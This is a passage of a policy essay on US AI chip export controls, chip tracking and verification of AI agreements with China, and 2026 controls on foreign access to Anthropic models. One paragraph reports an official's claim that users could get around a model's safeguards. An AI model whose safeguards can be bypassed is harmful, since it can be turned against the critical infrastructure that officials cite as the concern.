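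By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. Its supporters wanted to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. One of these measures would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. The same day, the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip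 sales* (2026)).

### Denying chips and verifying an agreement

The same few companies make it possible both to keep chips from China and to count the chips China has. These aims can interfere with each other, although to a researcher in 2018 they looked like two uses of one tool.

Washington needs suppliers' cooperation to deny China chips, but it needs China's cooperation to verify an agreement. The Chinese government would have to let inspectors into data centres or accept chips that report on their users, and China would have to keep using chips that both sides can trace. A country that cannot buy chips openly will smuggle them or make its own, and neither smuggled nor domestic chips appear in Nvidia's sales records.

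Fairly small gaps in the chip count would matter. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer ran 100,000 untracked H100s at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 3. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought several times that many chips into China by the end of 2025.

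Chinese-made chips are also hard to count from outside China. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, which is too much uncertainty for an inspector to work with. If the controls push Chinese companies from Nvidia to Huawei, they reduce China's compute now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

Beijing's reaction to the Chip Security Act was an early sign of how it might receive chips that send information to Washington. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*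 that such features would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments.

So a proposal that Congress had not passed was enough to make a legally exported American chip suspect in China. In August, within weeks of the summons, the authorities there were telling companies to avoid buying the H20. But the episode is a poor test of whether Beijing would accept verification. Its regulators may have wanted a reason to send buyers to Huawei, and they objected to one-sided surveillance. Nobody had offered China the right to inspect American data centres in return. In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill, but on the grounds that they threatened global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

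Some people think the two aims are compatible. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that governance features need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, since buyers can be allowed to inspect the design. The Chip Security Act is partly consistent with this approach because it doesn't call for kill switches. But it leaves the Commerce Department's other powers unchanged, so a Chinese buyer has no guarantee that a later rule won't require one.

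Records made for enforcement could also serve a treaty later, which is why Rehman wants the register of exported chips to be compulsory. A register would help most with chips in third countries and, if it also covered chips in the United States, with the American side of an agreement. The June text excludes chips in the United States, so Washington would learn where other countries' chips are without Beijing learning anything about American ones.

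*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Only one depends on features inside the chip, so inspectors would not have to trust the chip's maker. They could instead attach their own monitoring devices to the hardware, or use interviews and protection for whistleblowers. In principle these methods would work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, so China's move to its own chips would not rule out an agreement. China would still have to consent, and engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment.

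Withholding chips might also help win that consent, because a country short of them has something to gain from an agreement that would let it buy more. The Act asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security features. But this works only if Washington is willing to sell. Amodei, who wants both verification and tight controls, has ruled out the most obvious trade by insisting that the controls stay in place during talks. Beijing has also refused to let in many of the H200s it could have had, which suggests that the offer of chips is losing value.

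Both aims depend on hardware being decisive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a focus on hardware no longer suits AI, so chip controls will largely fail to slow China. If so, verification has the same weakness, because inspectors counting chips would also miss progress from other sources.

### Export controls on AI models

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that in effect created a licensing system, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The order barred foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on unspecified national security grounds (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Anthropic took both down, presumably because it sells to the public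 and could not easily check each user's citizenship. Access returned about three weeks later.

Officials have since given their reasons. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the US and allied countries. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government found that users could get around its safeguards. He said the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). This is Michael's side of a dispute with Anthropic, which he has kept out of Pentagon work.

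The Biden administration had planned a narrower control on models. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2026 order instead governed who could use a model that stayed on American servers.

Software is usually harder to withhold than chips, but when customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off in an afternoon. The government can force the developer to do so. It still can't cut off access to models that anyone can download, including the best ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. As a result, a power that Washington had built up to hold back China worked fastest on an American company, and it cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else.

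BIS can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual duty to ask for public comments and from most court review. The 2022 chip controls began with letters to Nvidia and AMD, weeks before BIS published a rule. Few people in AI safety complained about the procedure then, when the main target was abroad.

The government stopped the use of a model it considered dangerous faster than any American safety law then allowed, which people worried about AI risk might welcome. But when Michael was asked in October 2026 whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. Officials can also use export controls against a company that has annoyed the government, and if an order doesn't specify its grounds, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was safety or retaliation. Sastry and colleagues had asked for procedural safeguards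 against this kind of misuse in hardware controls, and the law Lutnick used has few of them.
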